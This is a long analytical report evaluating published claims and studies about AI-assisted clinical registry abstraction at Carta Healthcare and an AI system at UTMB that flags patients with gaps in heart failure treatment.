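IRR is more informative when the readers are independent. If two people read a chart separately and both find an infection on the third day, the second reading is evidence that the first is correct. Health Catalyst describes roughly this arrangement at Banner Health, where leaders select cases at random, each abstractor enters answers for the same case, and the team then discusses the differences.

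Agreement between two readers is weaker evidence if both began with the same suggestion from Claude. Suppose Claude's drafts contain the second reader's mistakes from the example above, with eight infections missing and two invented, and both readers accept them. They would then agree on all 1,000 patients, which would raise kappa to 1, but recall would still be 60%.

Abstractors will catch some of Claude's mistakes, but a mistake that is hard for one abstractor to notice is usually hard for the other too. If Lighthouse never retrieved the clinic note that mentions the infection, both will see the same evidence, with no mention of infection, and the same confident explanation. A good draft may well make an abstractor more accurate, and the drafts could improve the data overall, but agreement between two abstractors who both saw the draft can't show that. Anthropic doesn't say whether the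 second reader at the 14 hospitals could see Claude's answers.

The figures Carta Healthcare published in October 2026 are more useful because they include hospitals that still abstracted manually. The company followed 11 NSQIP hospitals through the audits of 2025 and 2026. In 2026, those using Lighthouse averaged 99.36% on the audit, compared with 99.32% for those abstracting manually, and every hospital reached the 98% benchmark. Brent Dover, Carta's chief executive, said that AI had not reduced these hospitals' accuracy.

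That is a fair reading of the scores, and it is reassuring for a hospital that mainly wants to save time. But AI brought almost no gain in accuracy, since the difference is four fields in 10,000. Anthropic's customer story says that Carta reduces abstraction time "while improving data quality", but these audits provide little evidence of that improvement.

The figures can't rule out a loss of quality either. Carta's release doesn't give the number of hospitals in each group or explain why only some had switched. All 11 probably belong to one health system, because *Carta Healthcare B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes*, a catalogue of the company's success stories, includes one about "Eleven Hospitals in a Single Health System" with the same full audit coverage. The catalogue entry reports sustained IRR, whereas the release reports accuracy. Carta's own team carried out the audit, with AI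 support. If that AI tends to miss the same infections as the one that drafted the answers, the audit would miss those that the abstractors missed, and the Lighthouse hospitals' scores would be too high.

### How often people get it wrong

People working without Lighthouse also make many errors, so any errors in its output should be compared with theirs. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) collected 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 that measured errors in clinical data, and pooled the results of 84 after removing outliers. Data that people had abstracted from medical records had an error rate of 6.57% (95% confidence interval 5.51% to 7.72%). The rate was 0.29% when one person typed data from a form into a computer and 0.14% when two people typed it independently, so most of the difficulty in abstraction is evidently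 in finding and interpreting the information.

At the average error rate of 6.57%, a case with 150 fields would contain about ten errors. But the rates for abstraction ranged widely, from 70 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields, or from 0.7% to almost 28%. Garza and colleagues couldn't explain the spread, because too few of the papers described how the abstractors had worked. They also warn that different ways of counting can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Their own extraction of numbers from the papers was not fully consistent either. One person did it and then repeated a tenth of it at least a year later, and the reliability for the number of errors was only 85%.

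The studies are old, and many of the charts must have been on paper. Electronic records have probably helped with illegible handwriting, but *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* (2015) found that the process was still inconsistent and that abstractors often paged through a record screen by screen. The rates come from research databases as well as registries, so 6.57% is not an estimate for NSQIP.

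The manual hospitals in Carta's October audit scored 99.32%, or 68 errors per 10,000 fields, slightly better than the best abstraction result in the pooled analysis. NSQIP abstractors may be that good, since they work full-time on one registry with detailed definitions. Or a registry audit may be an easier test than the comparisons researchers make, perhaps because the second reader can see the first reader's answers and corrects only what looks wrong. If so, both groups' scores overstate their accuracy. Both explanations are probably partly true, but manual scores differ so much between the audit and the research that comparing Lighthouse's 99% with the researchers' 93% can't show that AI has removed most human error. Carta's manual group is a much better comparison.

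### Dover's case for reviewing everything

In his November 2026 article, Dover draws a different lesson from the research on human error, arguing that registries should stop relying on audits of a sample and use AI to help review every case. He points out that an audit can't reveal errors in charts that nobody reopened. Registries adopted sampling because reading every chart twice costs too much, and AI that links each answer to its source in the chart could remove that obstacle. He adds that abstractors are inconsistent, citing a comparison of trauma registries in which coding and scoring varied widely between hospitals.

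He also cites the pooled analysis, but his range of 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields covers all four methods that Garza and colleagues studied, including typing and optical scanning. The lowest rate for abstraction was 70 per 10,000. The mistake doesn't help his case, because abstraction's pooled rate of 6.57% would have been stronger evidence.

How much a sample misses depends on the kind of error, and Dover is right that a sample is inadequate for rare and serious ones. Suppose a hospital submits 1,500 cases, 30 of them with a wound infection, and its abstractors missed 12 of the 30. An audit that re-reads a random 10%, or 150 cases, will on average include about one of the 12 missed infections, and has a 28% chance of including none. Dover mentions that surgical programmes flag any variable on which readers disagree more than 5% of the time. That rule wouldn't help here, because the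 12 errors are less than 1% of the answers to the infection question. Even if the audit found one, the other 11 patients' records would stay wrong.

Dover's argument is weaker for common errors. If an abstractor misreads a definition and gets the same field wrong in 5% of cases, a random sample of 150 would contain about seven or eight examples on average and is almost certain to contain at least one. The main benefit Carta reported from checking every field at the 11 hospitals was finding the same error across many cases, which a sample is also good at finding. Carta didn't report how many problems the full review caught that a 10% audit would have missed, the figure that would best support Dover's argument.

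Sampling is also adequate for estimating a hospital's overall error rate. In the imaginary hospital, 150 cases with 150 fields each provide 22,500 answers to compare. If the errors are reasonably spread out, that is enough to estimate a 1% error rate to within about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

A full review also takes up abstractors' time when the AI flags correct fields. The 14 hospitals' 22,000 cases contain about 3.3 million fields. If the AI wrongly flagged one field in 100, abstractors would have 33,000 false alarms to check. At two minutes each, that would take 1,100 hours, a substantial part of the time Lighthouse saves. The real number could be much lower, but Carta hasn't published the false-alarm rate or the hours its team spent.

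The more serious difficulty is a lack of independence. An AI that reads every chart will make the same kind of mistake in every chart, and if it also drafted the answers, it is unlikely to catch those mistakes. A person who re-reads a few charts without seeing the drafts can find what the AI tends to miss. So registries would do better to keep the sample of charts that people re-read and add AI review to it. They could also add extra cases to the sample in which the software and the abstractor agreed that nothing had gone wrong, since a missed complication would be among those.

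Checking every submitted case would still miss the operations that hospitals never submit. Edward Yap, an anaesthesiologist who led a study of heart complications after surgery, told the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research that these complications affect about 1% to 5% of patients who have moderate- to high-risk operations. NSQIP uses a random sample from a short period, which can give an inaccurate picture of a hospital when events are that rare, even if every sampled case is abstracted perfectly.

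The American College of Surgeons plans to automate data collection, beginning with NSQIP and two related registries, so that hospitals can capture many more patients in near real time. That would address Yap's objection better than any audit could. But people would then read a smaller share of the charts behind each hospital's results, so the few charts that someone re-reads without a draft would matter more.

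## How AI abstraction has performed at other hospitals

Carta hasn't published the method behind its time savings or its 99% agreement at the 14 hospitals, but researchers have tested language models on similar work and described their methods. Carta's own staff ran the test most relevant to its claims, on heart procedures. Other teams have studied sepsis, cancer, stroke and bowel disease.

### A federal sepsis measure at UC San Diego

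*Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on SEP-1. This federal measure tracks whether patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, receive the right blood tests, antibiotics and fluids in time. Missing one item fails the whole case. An abstractor works through 63 steps to decide whether a case passes, fails or falls outside the measure.

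The team took 100 cases that two hospitals had abstracted by hand and reported to the government in early 2022. They turned the 63 steps into a computer program, in which fixed rules handled structured data such as signs of organ failure in blood results. When a step depended on free text, the program found the six passages in the patient's notes that most resembled the question and passed them to SOLAR 10.7B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

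The system and the abstractors put 90 of the 100 cases in the same category, with a kappa of 0.82. The physician who chairs the university's sepsis committee judged the ten disagreements, siding with the model in four and with the abstractor in six. In the four cases decided in the model's favor, the abstractors had missed evidence of organ failure or recorded a different time for the infection. Three of the model's six errors came from data the program had never retrieved, such as blood pressures from an arterial line, and the team later added those fields. In another case, the model mistook palliative radiotherapy for a decision to give comfort care only.

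If the model and the abstractors were right in all 90 cases where they agreed, the model was right 94 times and the abstractors 96. The physician re-checked a random tenth of those 90 cases and found no mistakes. The article doesn't mention hiding the source of each answer from the physician, and knowing the source could have influenced the verdicts.

This 90% can't be compared directly with Carta's 99%, because it is a share of whole cases and Carta's figure is a share of fields. If two readers agreed on 99% of fields, each case had 150 fields, and the disagreements fell at random, they would agree on every field in only 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, of cases. A SEP-1 case can also end up in the right category even if one of the answers leading to it is wrong, so there is no simple way to convert one figure into the other.

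People also find SEP-1 hard. Boussina and colleagues cite earlier research in which three reviewers at three hospitals reached a kappa of only 0.39 on whether cases passed. UC San Diego Health disclosed that Boussina co-founded and part-owns Healcisio, a digital health start-up that received some of the funding for their own study. The researchers didn't time anyone or give abstractors the tool, so their results can't support a claim about speed. But the results make it plausible that a much stronger model could draft good answers for a complicated measure.

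### Carta's test on heart procedures

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude on two registries run by the American College of Cardiology. Two of the four authors work for Carta and the other two advise it, but the results are easier to believe because they are less favorable than Carta's marketing.

In a pilot with three patients at one hospital, Claude searched each chart for documents that might answer each question. Abstractors used the results to decide which documents to give the model for each group of questions. The main test used the records of 25 patients at a second hospital, all from CathPCI, a registry of procedures to examine and open the heart's arteries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the complex questions and Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. Sonnet 4.6 is newer than the Sonnet 4 in Carta's published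 pipeline, but the study doesn't show that Lighthouse now uses it.

Two certified abstractors independently answered every question before seeing Claude's output, then settled their differences by discussion. Claude's answer matched their consensus exactly in 87% of 4,214 cases and partly in another 2%. Claude was wrong in 9% and declined to answer in 1%. The two abstractors had agreed about 98% of the time.

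Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Average accuracy | Worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% | 78.3% |
| Whether the patient had a condition | 41 | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory results and measurements | 10 | 90.1% | 72.0% |
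| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 12.0% |
| Time of an event | 4 | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Claude was correct about diabetes and high blood pressure for all 25 patients. It gave the correct reason for the visit to the catheter laboratory for only three patients, and the correct arrival time for five. Its accuracy on weight, which Anthropic uses as an example of why context matters, was 72%.

An arrival time is hard to abstract because the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may each have recorded a different one. Matheson and colleagues think the model had trouble reconciling such sources. But the low scores may also have another cause. Claude received the entire record for arrival and discharge times, but only selected documents for most questions. Carta's engineers argue that irrelevant material can mislead a model, so some of these errors may reflect a lack of context engineering,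 though the study's design can't separate the two causes.

Although Claude was prompted to answer only when confident, it declined just 4.9% of the timing questions and averaged 62% accuracy on them. This is a problem for a product like Lighthouse because abstractors could work faster if the model reliably flagged the answers that needed checking.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to Claude. The reference answers came from the same two abstractors, so any mistake they shared counted against the model. Matheson and colleagues argue that the hardest questions do have clear answers because the abstractors seldom disagreed, but they didn't record which questions the abstractors disagreed on. The abstractors disagreed on two percent of 4,214 answers, or about 84. The two questions with the worst results had only 50 answers between them, so the abstractors could in principle have disagreed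 on all 50.

About 169 questions applied to each patient, and overall accuracy was 89.6%, so an abstractor would have to correct or fill in 17 or 18 answers per patient. This is the closest public estimate of how often Claude's drafts need correcting. Lighthouse may well do better in daily use, because the study's prompts included the registry's definitions and general instructions but apparently not the advice abstractors give Carta about each field. The scores for single questions are very uncertain because the study covered only 25 patients.

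### Cancer records in North Carolina and South Korea

*Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, covering 5,939 people with one of seven cancers. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four other models for eight facts about each patient, then compared the answers with entries that certified specialists at UNC Health had made by hand. UNC Health is an investor in Carta, but the researchers didn't use Carta's software.

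The reported score for most fields was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R): F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7, for example, give an F1 of about 0.79. The best models scored around 0.8 on the tumour's grade, stage and side of the body, and averaged about 0.77 on its exact site and on counts of lymph nodes.

Dates were the hardest to extract, as in Carta's test. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time and came within 30 days about 85% of the time. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the date is often in a report's metadata rather than its text. When Claude couldn't establish the day, it typically gave only the month or year.

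A working product could score higher or lower than these models did. The team gave the models the official coding instructions but didn't tune the prompts for each field, so a company that did could probably get higher scores. But the team also used the registry's date of diagnosis to choose which reports the models would see, from 60 days before it to a year after, and software abstracting a new patient's records wouldn't have that date.

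Claude was narrowly the best model overall. GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model that hospitals can run on their own computers, was often close behind and did better on stage and side of the body. Claude cost about 45 times as much as the other models in the team's setup. Crowder's claim that no other model on Bedrock could match Claude's reasoning may have been true when Carta chose Claude, but registry work may no longer require it.

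*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared manual abstraction with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on records of breast cancer surgery from five hospitals in South Korea. Five surgeons abstracted 1,366 cases by hand, and two physicians used Claude to process 1,734 different cases. Four surgeons checked 18 fields in 50 cases from each group. They found no errors in the manual data and 83 errors in Claude's 900 fields, an accuracy of 90.8%.

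Claude had the most difficulty with patients who had more than one operation, failing to combine the information from successive operations for 122 of 260 (47%). It also left the cancer's stage blank more often than the surgeons did (12% against 3%), but it omitted lymph node information less often (9% against 22%).

Kang and colleagues report that Claude reduced the physicians' work from about 1,025 hours to 96, a cut of 91%. But the surgeons recorded 89 variables for each patient, while Claude recorded only 31. The time per variable fell from about 30 seconds to 6, a cut of nearly 80%. The physicians also checked the accuracy of only a sample of Claude's answers, whereas Carta's abstractors review every draft. As expected, Carta's savings are smaller.

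Models tend to do better when they read one document instead of a whole chart. *Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data* compared the two models on 100 reports of thrombectomy, an operation that removes a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. GPT-4 extracted 94.0% of the entries correctly and Llama 93.5%. Both were nearly perfect at identifying the side of the brain with the blockage, but their accuracy fell to 87% and 90% for its exact location.

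### Clinicians with and without AI

The studies so far scored a model's answers before anyone had corrected them. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to Carta's, in which a person reviews each draft alongside the passages that support it. At Mount Sinai in New York, two residents, a fellow and a medical student each abstracted ten patients' charts by hand and another ten with drafts from Google's medical model, MedGemma.

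With the drafts, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 10 to 32 percentage points. The drafts helped clinicians most with facts scattered across several notes and little with facts that were easy to find.

The drafts were far from perfect. In a separate benchmark, MedGemma alone averaged 69% accuracy and found none of the recorded values for some variables, such as the location of a patient's Crohn's disease. The clinicians and the model together apparently did better than either alone, although the two tests didn't score exactly the same variables. This is encouraging for Carta's "hybrid intelligence" because it suggests that drafts can be useful without being very accurate.

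The gain in accuracy would probably be much smaller at Carta's hospitals. These clinicians got almost a third of the answers wrong when working by hand, while NSQIP abstractors who already score above 99% on audits have little room to improve. The reference answers, which came from one clinician, were also imperfect. When independent raters agreed with each other, they matched those answers only 81% of the time.

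### Layer Health at Fairview and Banner

Layer Health, a Boston company founded by AI researchers from MIT, sells software that works much like Lighthouse. In November 2026 it announced agreements with two large health systems.

The first, on 6 November, was with Fairview Health Services in Minneapolis. In *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction*, Pennic (2026) reported time savings of more than 70% per chart and accuracy above 98%. Those figures come from unnamed "peer health systems", not from Fairview. Fairview plans to begin with a stroke registry and to validate the software on its own historical data before extending it to cancer and heart registries.

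Layer Health's other claims are lower. In a white paper, it advertises a cut of over 50% in abstraction time, and its page *Better than human performance at complex chart abstraction* reports a cut of over 65% for a national surgical registry. That registry is the closest match to Carta's work on NSQIP, and the figure is almost the same as Carta's "up to 66%", but it is another vendor's claim without a published study. Layer Health does at least explain in *Clinical Registry Automation* that it gets its baseline by measuring abstractors' time per case before it turns the AI on.

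On 19 November, Layer Health (2026) announced that Banner Health had invested in the company and would adopt its software. Banner has 33 hospitals in six states. EconoTimes' *Banner Health Plans To Bring Registry Work In-House With Layer Health* (2026) pointed out that Layer Health didn't specify how many will use the software. The plan covers more than a dozen registries and would bring work that Banner now outsources back in-house. Neither company estimated the savings or gave a timetable.

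Because Banner is an investor, its choice is weaker evidence of quality, as are the choices of the health systems that own part of Carta. Intermountain Health, in Utah, is also both a Layer Health investor and customer, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Intermountain Invests in Layer Health Data Abstraction Platform* (2025).

Banner was also using Claude by January 2026. EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats up* reported that 85% of Banner's clinicians who used it described faster work with higher accuracy. That figure came from Anthropic and reflects clinicians' impressions of their own work, not a test of abstraction. There is no public evidence that Banner's registry software runs on Claude. Layer Health refers only to "advanced large language models" and doesn't appear to have named the one it uses.

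### How far this supports Carta's claims

Carta's time savings are plausible. The annual totals for the 14 hospitals imply a 33% to 55% cut in time, which is less than Neuse and colleagues measured with a weaker model. Their study used different charts and questions, so it can't confirm Carta's numbers.

An error rate of around 1% after human review is plausible too, although it would depend heavily on the reviewers. If Claude's drafts for NSQIP are about as accurate as those in Carta's heart study, a case with 150 fields would contain about 15 mistakes, and the abstractor would have to correct 14 of them to reach that rate. That would be hard in the 15 to 22 minutes Anthropic reports for a routine case. It would be easier if most of the mistakes were in a few questions that abstractors know are difficult, as they were in the heart study, where 18 of the 157 questions scored below 80%.

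None of these studies used NSQIP, so they don't show whether Lighthouse finds surgical complications reliably. The 96% accuracy on drugs and events in Carta's heart study doesn't show this either, because most of the 25 patients presumably had few complications to find.

Carta's claim to improve data quality has little support beyond the gain at Mount Sinai, where quality started very low. Its claim to halve costs is untested, because none of these studies compared total spending on wages and software with and without AI.

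The most doubtful claim is that the time for complex cases falls from five or six hours to 90 minutes. The Korean surgeons' cases took about 45 minutes each by hand and Mount Sinai's took less than ten, so neither study included cases this long. Long surgical cases often involve several operations and conflicting notes, and Claude made many of its mistakes in those conditions. An abstractor might still save hours on such a case if Claude finds most of the relevant passages, but would have to check its conclusions more carefully than on a routine case.

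## How UTMB uses Claude to look for missed heart treatment

Carta's abstractors review every chart that goes to the registry, so they can notice when Claude's draft is wrong. At UTMB, cardiologists open a chart because the software has put that patient on a list. If the software overlooks a patient, it doesn't prompt a cardiologist to open the chart, where they could catch the error. This makes the system harder to evaluate than Carta's Lighthouse, and Qualified Health has published fewer figures about it than Carta has about Lighthouse.

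UTMB was working on the problem well before the January announcements. *UTMB Health AI Innovation Show and Tell*, a May 2025 slide presentation by UTMB's chief digital and AI officer, Peter McCaffrey, lists "Gaps of Care" among the assistants on the hospital's internal chat platform. Any care-gap assistant in use that spring must have run on a different model, because Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it names in connection with the cardiology system, until September.

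### From scattered records to a list of patients

The software first combines a patient's notes, laboratory results, imaging reports and procedure records from different departments into what Qualified Health calls a unified patient profile. Claude extracts the relevant clinical facts from the profile, and the platform links each one to its source in the record, then compares them with criteria from treatment guidelines. Justin Norden, Qualified Health's chief executive, said in Anthropic's advertisement on Axios that University of Texas physicians had helped match the system to how they wanted to treat patients.

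Cardiologists at UTMB's Sealy Heart and Vascular Institute log in to the platform and see a list of patients with possible gaps, along with their relevant history. They check a case and, if they agree, notify the patient's care team, according to Anthropic's *Qualified Health and the University of Texas System use Claude*. Norden said there that the system makes no fully automated clinical decisions and that clinicians review every output. He must mean every patient on the list, since leaving someone off is also an output and clinicians can't be reviewing all of those in a population of a million.

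Neither company has published the criteria, the prompts or the method for choosing between conflicting records. It is also unclear whether Claude itself decides who qualifies. Anthropic writes that the platform applies "precise, guideline-based clinical criteria", which could mean either that ordinary code applies fixed rules to the facts Claude extracts, or that a prompt gives Claude the guideline and asks whether the patient qualifies.

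Atman Health, another company working on heart failure, uses a language model to interpret records and talk to patients, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the clinical decisions, as Hodson (2026) reported in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. The engine always gives the same answer for the same facts, and a cardiologist can read the rule that produced it, but the language model can still give the engine a wrong fact. A language model that makes the decision itself may better handle exceptions that no rule covers, such as a patient who fainted on a small dose, but it may also give a different answer if it reads the same record again.

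Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* that such a system should not be a single autonomous agent, a view similar to Atman's. Qualified Health probably uses a mixture of rules and model judgement, as UC San Diego's researchers did for sepsis, but it hasn't confirmed this.

### The drugs and doses

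Heart failure means the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only under abnormally high pressure. Doctors classify it by ejection fraction, the share of blood the main pumping chamber ejects with each beat. A healthy heart ejects more than half. The evidence for drug treatment is strongest in patients with a reduced ejection fraction, which in the United States means 40% or less.

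Guideline-directed medical therapy (GDMT) is the set of drugs and doses that cardiology guidelines recommend for heart failure. The current US guideline is the *2022 AHA/ACC/HFSA Guideline for the Management of Heart Failure* (Heidenreich and colleagues, 2022). For patients with a reduced ejection fraction, GDMT now includes four drug classes, according to Guideline Central's summary, *Heart Failure* (2022). The table gives one common drug from each class and its usual target dose.

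| Class | Example | Usual target dose | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta blocker | Metoprolol succinate | 200 mg once a day | Slows the heart and shields it from stress hormones |
| ARNI, ACE inhibitor or ARB | Sacubitril-valsartan (an ARNI) | 97/103 mg twice a day | Relaxes the blood vessels |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist (MRA) | Spironolactone | 25–50 mg once a day | Blocks a hormone that makes the body retain salt |
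| SGLT2 inhibitor | Empagliflozin | 10 mg once a day | Makes the kidneys pass more sugar and salt |

Doctors usually start most of these drugs at a low dose and raise it over months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values at each step. Many patients never reach the target dose. According to Hodson's article, about 1% of eligible patients in major registries are on target doses of at least three classes of these drugs. *Achieving Optimal GDMT*, a set of teaching slides (Amin, 2024), cites 2019 research in which up to 50% to 80% of eligible patients stayed on a dose below target, or on none, over 12 months.

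The recommendations are weaker for patients whose ejection fraction is above 40%, so a missing beta blocker may be an obvious care gap in some patients but debatable in others.

The definitions also change. On 28 August the European Society of Cardiology (2026) published a new heart failure guideline, which counts any ejection fraction below 50% as reduced, according to the medical reference service epocrates. American practice hasn't followed yet. ConsultantLive's *ACC Updates Expert Consensus Pathway HFpEF Management* describes new US advice from this summer that still works within the 2022 guideline. If UTMB adopted the European threshold, patients with an ejection fraction of 45% could join the list even though their treatment hadn't changed. Qualified Health would need to record which version of the criteria produced each count, for the same reason that Carta needs to record its prompt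 changes.

### An invented patient with kidney disease

Suppose a 68-year-old woman had an ejection fraction of 32% when it was last measured, eight months ago. She takes sacubitril-valsartan at the target dose and 50 mg of metoprolol succinate a day, and her blood pressure and pulse would allow a higher dose of metoprolol. She takes neither spironolactone nor an SGLT2 inhibitor. Her latest eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 27, compared with 90 or more in a healthy young adult. In June a kidney specialist wrote, "Spironolactone stopped, potassium 5.9", a dangerously high level.

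These facts come from a scan report, a medication list, the laboratory system and the specialist's free-text note. The software combines them into one profile. Claude extracts each value with its date and source, and the platform checks the four drug classes.

| Class | Facts from the chart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARNI | At target dose | No gap |
| Beta blocker | 50 mg a day, target 200 mg | Possible gap: raise the dose |
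| SGLT2 inhibitor | None; eGFR of 27 is above the usual minimum of 20 for empagliflozin | Possible gap: start the drug |
| MRA | None; eGFR of 27 is below the usual minimum of 30, and potassium was high in June | Rightly withheld |

The woman appears on the cardiologist's list with two suggestions. The cardiologist opens the sources, perhaps decides to start empagliflozin now and raise the metoprolol later, and contacts the care team. A program that only compared her medication list with the guideline would have reported a third gap and suggested a drug that had already harmed her.

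A rule based on kidney function alone would prevent that mistake today but might not next month. If her eGFR recovered to 32 and her potassium was normal, she would meet the usual criteria for spironolactone. The advice against it would appear only in the specialist's note, and the need to read such notes is the best reason to use a language model here.

The system could also fail in ways that are harder to see. If a clinic outside UTMB had prescribed empagliflozin last week, the profile might not include it, and the cardiologist would waste a few minutes on a false alarm. If Claude instead took an eGFR of 17 from a week when the woman was in hospital with a severe infection, the platform would wrongly rule out empagliflozin, and the cardiologist would probably never find out.

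Sometimes the chart has no up-to-date measurement for a careful reader to find. In a study of more than 340,000 adults with newly recorded heart failure and a reduced ejection fraction, only 33.8% had a repeat heart scan within a year, according to Truveta's *New study reveals major gaps in follow up care for patients*. About 71% of those who did had improved. A cardiologist might reasonably order a new scan for the invented patient before changing the treatment much.

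### A criterion for valve disease

The UTMB system also looks for patients who may need a procedure for a diseased heart valve. The companies haven't published those criteria either, but a national quality programme called Target: Aortic Stenosis suggests what they could look like. In aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart becomes too narrow. According to Elmariah, the programme measures whether patients with severe stenosis and symptoms receive a new valve within 90 days.

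To apply this, software has to find a scan that shows severe narrowing, which usually means blood passes through the valve at four metres a second or faster. It then has to find symptoms such as breathlessness or fainting, which are mostly recorded in free text, and check that the patient hasn't already had, booked or declined the operation. A patient who declined surgery after discussing it with a surgeon has no care gap, but the only record of that decision may be one sentence in a clinic letter.

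Elmariah cites retrospective data in which 19.5% of patients who waited more than 90 days for a catheter-delivered valve died within three years, compared with 13.7% of those treated sooner. Some of that difference may be because frailer patients wait longer. Still, a missed valve referral is probably more serious than a slightly low dose of metoprolol, so any published results should count the two separately.

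### "As many as a third" and "dozens"

Anthropic reports that in its first month the platform found that as many as a third of patients with heart failure had room for better drug treatment. That share is believable and, if anything, low. *GDMT Is Great . . . If Prescribed*, a review of charts at a Philadelphia hospital, found that only 15% of 40 patients with a reduced or previously reduced ejection fraction were taking all four recommended drug classes when they were admitted. AJMC's *GDMT Underused for Heart Failure in Underserved FQHC Population* reports that at a clinic for mostly uninsured patients, 34% of those with an ejection fraction below 50% had a prescription for an SGLT2 inhibitor and 29% had one for an MRA.

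UTMB's figure may be lower for several reasons. Its doctors may prescribe better. The software may correctly exclude patients who can't take a drug, whereas simple prescribing counts include them. "Patients with heart failure" may mean everyone with the diagnosis, and if half of them have a reduced ejection fraction, a third of the total could be two-thirds of that half. Or the software may be missing a lot of people. Anthropic doesn't give the number of patients, the types of heart failure or the size of the shortfall that counted as a gap, so it isn't possible to tell which of these reasons apply. The phrase "as many as" also suggests that the figure is an upper estimate.

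Anthropic also reports that the initial wave of review flagged "dozens of patients" with opportunities for better medication. It says cardiologists "could then validate" these and notify care teams, so the dozens may be candidates rather than confirmed cases. Nothing published gives the number of patients whose treatment changed.

About 7.7 million Americans have heart failure, by Hodson's figure, or roughly 2.3% of the population. If UTMB's million patients were typical, about 23,000 would have it, and a third of those would be more than 7,500. A cardiologist spending ten minutes on each of those 7,500 charts would need about 1,250 hours, well over half a working year. UTMB may have far fewer active heart failure patients, but the software can evidently produce names faster than cardiologists can check them, so the order of the list matters. Neither company has explained how the platform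 ranks patients.

UTMB's best-publicised success with AI in cardiology came from a system that reads images, not from Claude, which reportedly reads records. In a sponsored article produced with *Texas Monthly*, UTMB (2026) described the case of David Hirsch, a police officer who received a letter after an AI program analysed CT scans of his lungs. Doctors found and treated a blockage in a major heart artery, and he recovered well. His cardiologist, Hani Jneid, said the diagnosis would otherwise have been missed for some time. UTMB also wrote that the heart institute uses AI to review medical records, including to find patients lost to follow-up, but described no patient found that way.

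### One million, two million, or 4–6 million

Anthropic's page gives two figures for the number of patients screened. The figure at the top is more than one million at UTMB, and a list further down gives two million for Qualified Health and the University of Texas System. The larger number most likely covers the whole UT System, which serves more than two million patients a year. UTMB was the only live site in January, so one million is the better figure for the early results, and two million was probably the planned total.

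Both companies also state that 4 to 6 million patients in Texas qualify for evidence-based care each year without anyone identifying them. Neither gives a source, and the estimate doesn't seem to have been published anywhere else. It would be between one in eight and one in five Texans, based on figures from the policy group Texas 2036 (2023), which put the state's uninsured population at nearly 5 million, or just over 16% of Texans.

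Heart failure can account for only a small part of this estimate. Texas has about 9% of the country's people, which implies roughly 700,000 residents with the condition. The estimate could be reasonable if it includes every overdue cancer screening and untreated case of high blood pressure. Qualified Health's release also refers to "tens of millions" of Americans, so the Texas figure may be a proportional share of some national estimate, though that is a guess. The figure doesn't measure how many people the UTMB system can help.

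### What clinicians' agreement leaves out

Qualified Health reported a "high level of agreement" between clinicians and the system but gave no percentage or number of cases. If clinicians agreed with the system on 45 of 50 flagged patients, for example, the agreement would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%.

It is also unclear what they agreed about. In the invented case, a cardiologist could confirm that the woman takes only 50 mg of metoprolol and still think it unwise to give her more. Agreement about the facts would mainly test Claude's reading, while agreement about the treatment would also test the criteria.

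Agreement on flagged patients, however the company defined it, measures only precision, which depends heavily on how common the gap is. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both columns, the software has 90% recall and 90% specificity (the share of patients without a gap whom it leaves off the list).

| Illustration | A common gap | A rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 20,000 | 100,000 |
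| Patients who truly have it | 6,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 5,400 | 450 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,400 | 9,950 |
| Total flags | 6,800 | 10,400 |
| Precision | 79% | 4% |
| Missed | 600 | 50 |

Cardiologists would agree with about four in five flags for the common gap and would probably find the list useful. They would reject 24 of every 25 flags for the rare condition and soon stop looking, even though the software scores the same on the other two measures. A good result for heart failure drugs therefore wouldn't guarantee one for rarer diseases. Raising the specificity to 99.5% in the second column would cut the false alarms to about 500 and increase precision to 47%. That may be achievable where a criterion depends on a definite measurement, as it does for a narrowed valve.

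Suppose a stricter version of the software screens the same 20,000 heart failure patients and flags only 1,000, of whom 790 have a gap. Clinicians would again agree with 79% of the flags, so a hospital that tracked only agreement would see no difference between the two versions. But the stricter version would find 13% of the patients with gaps, compared with 90% for the original, and would miss 5,210 people instead of 600.

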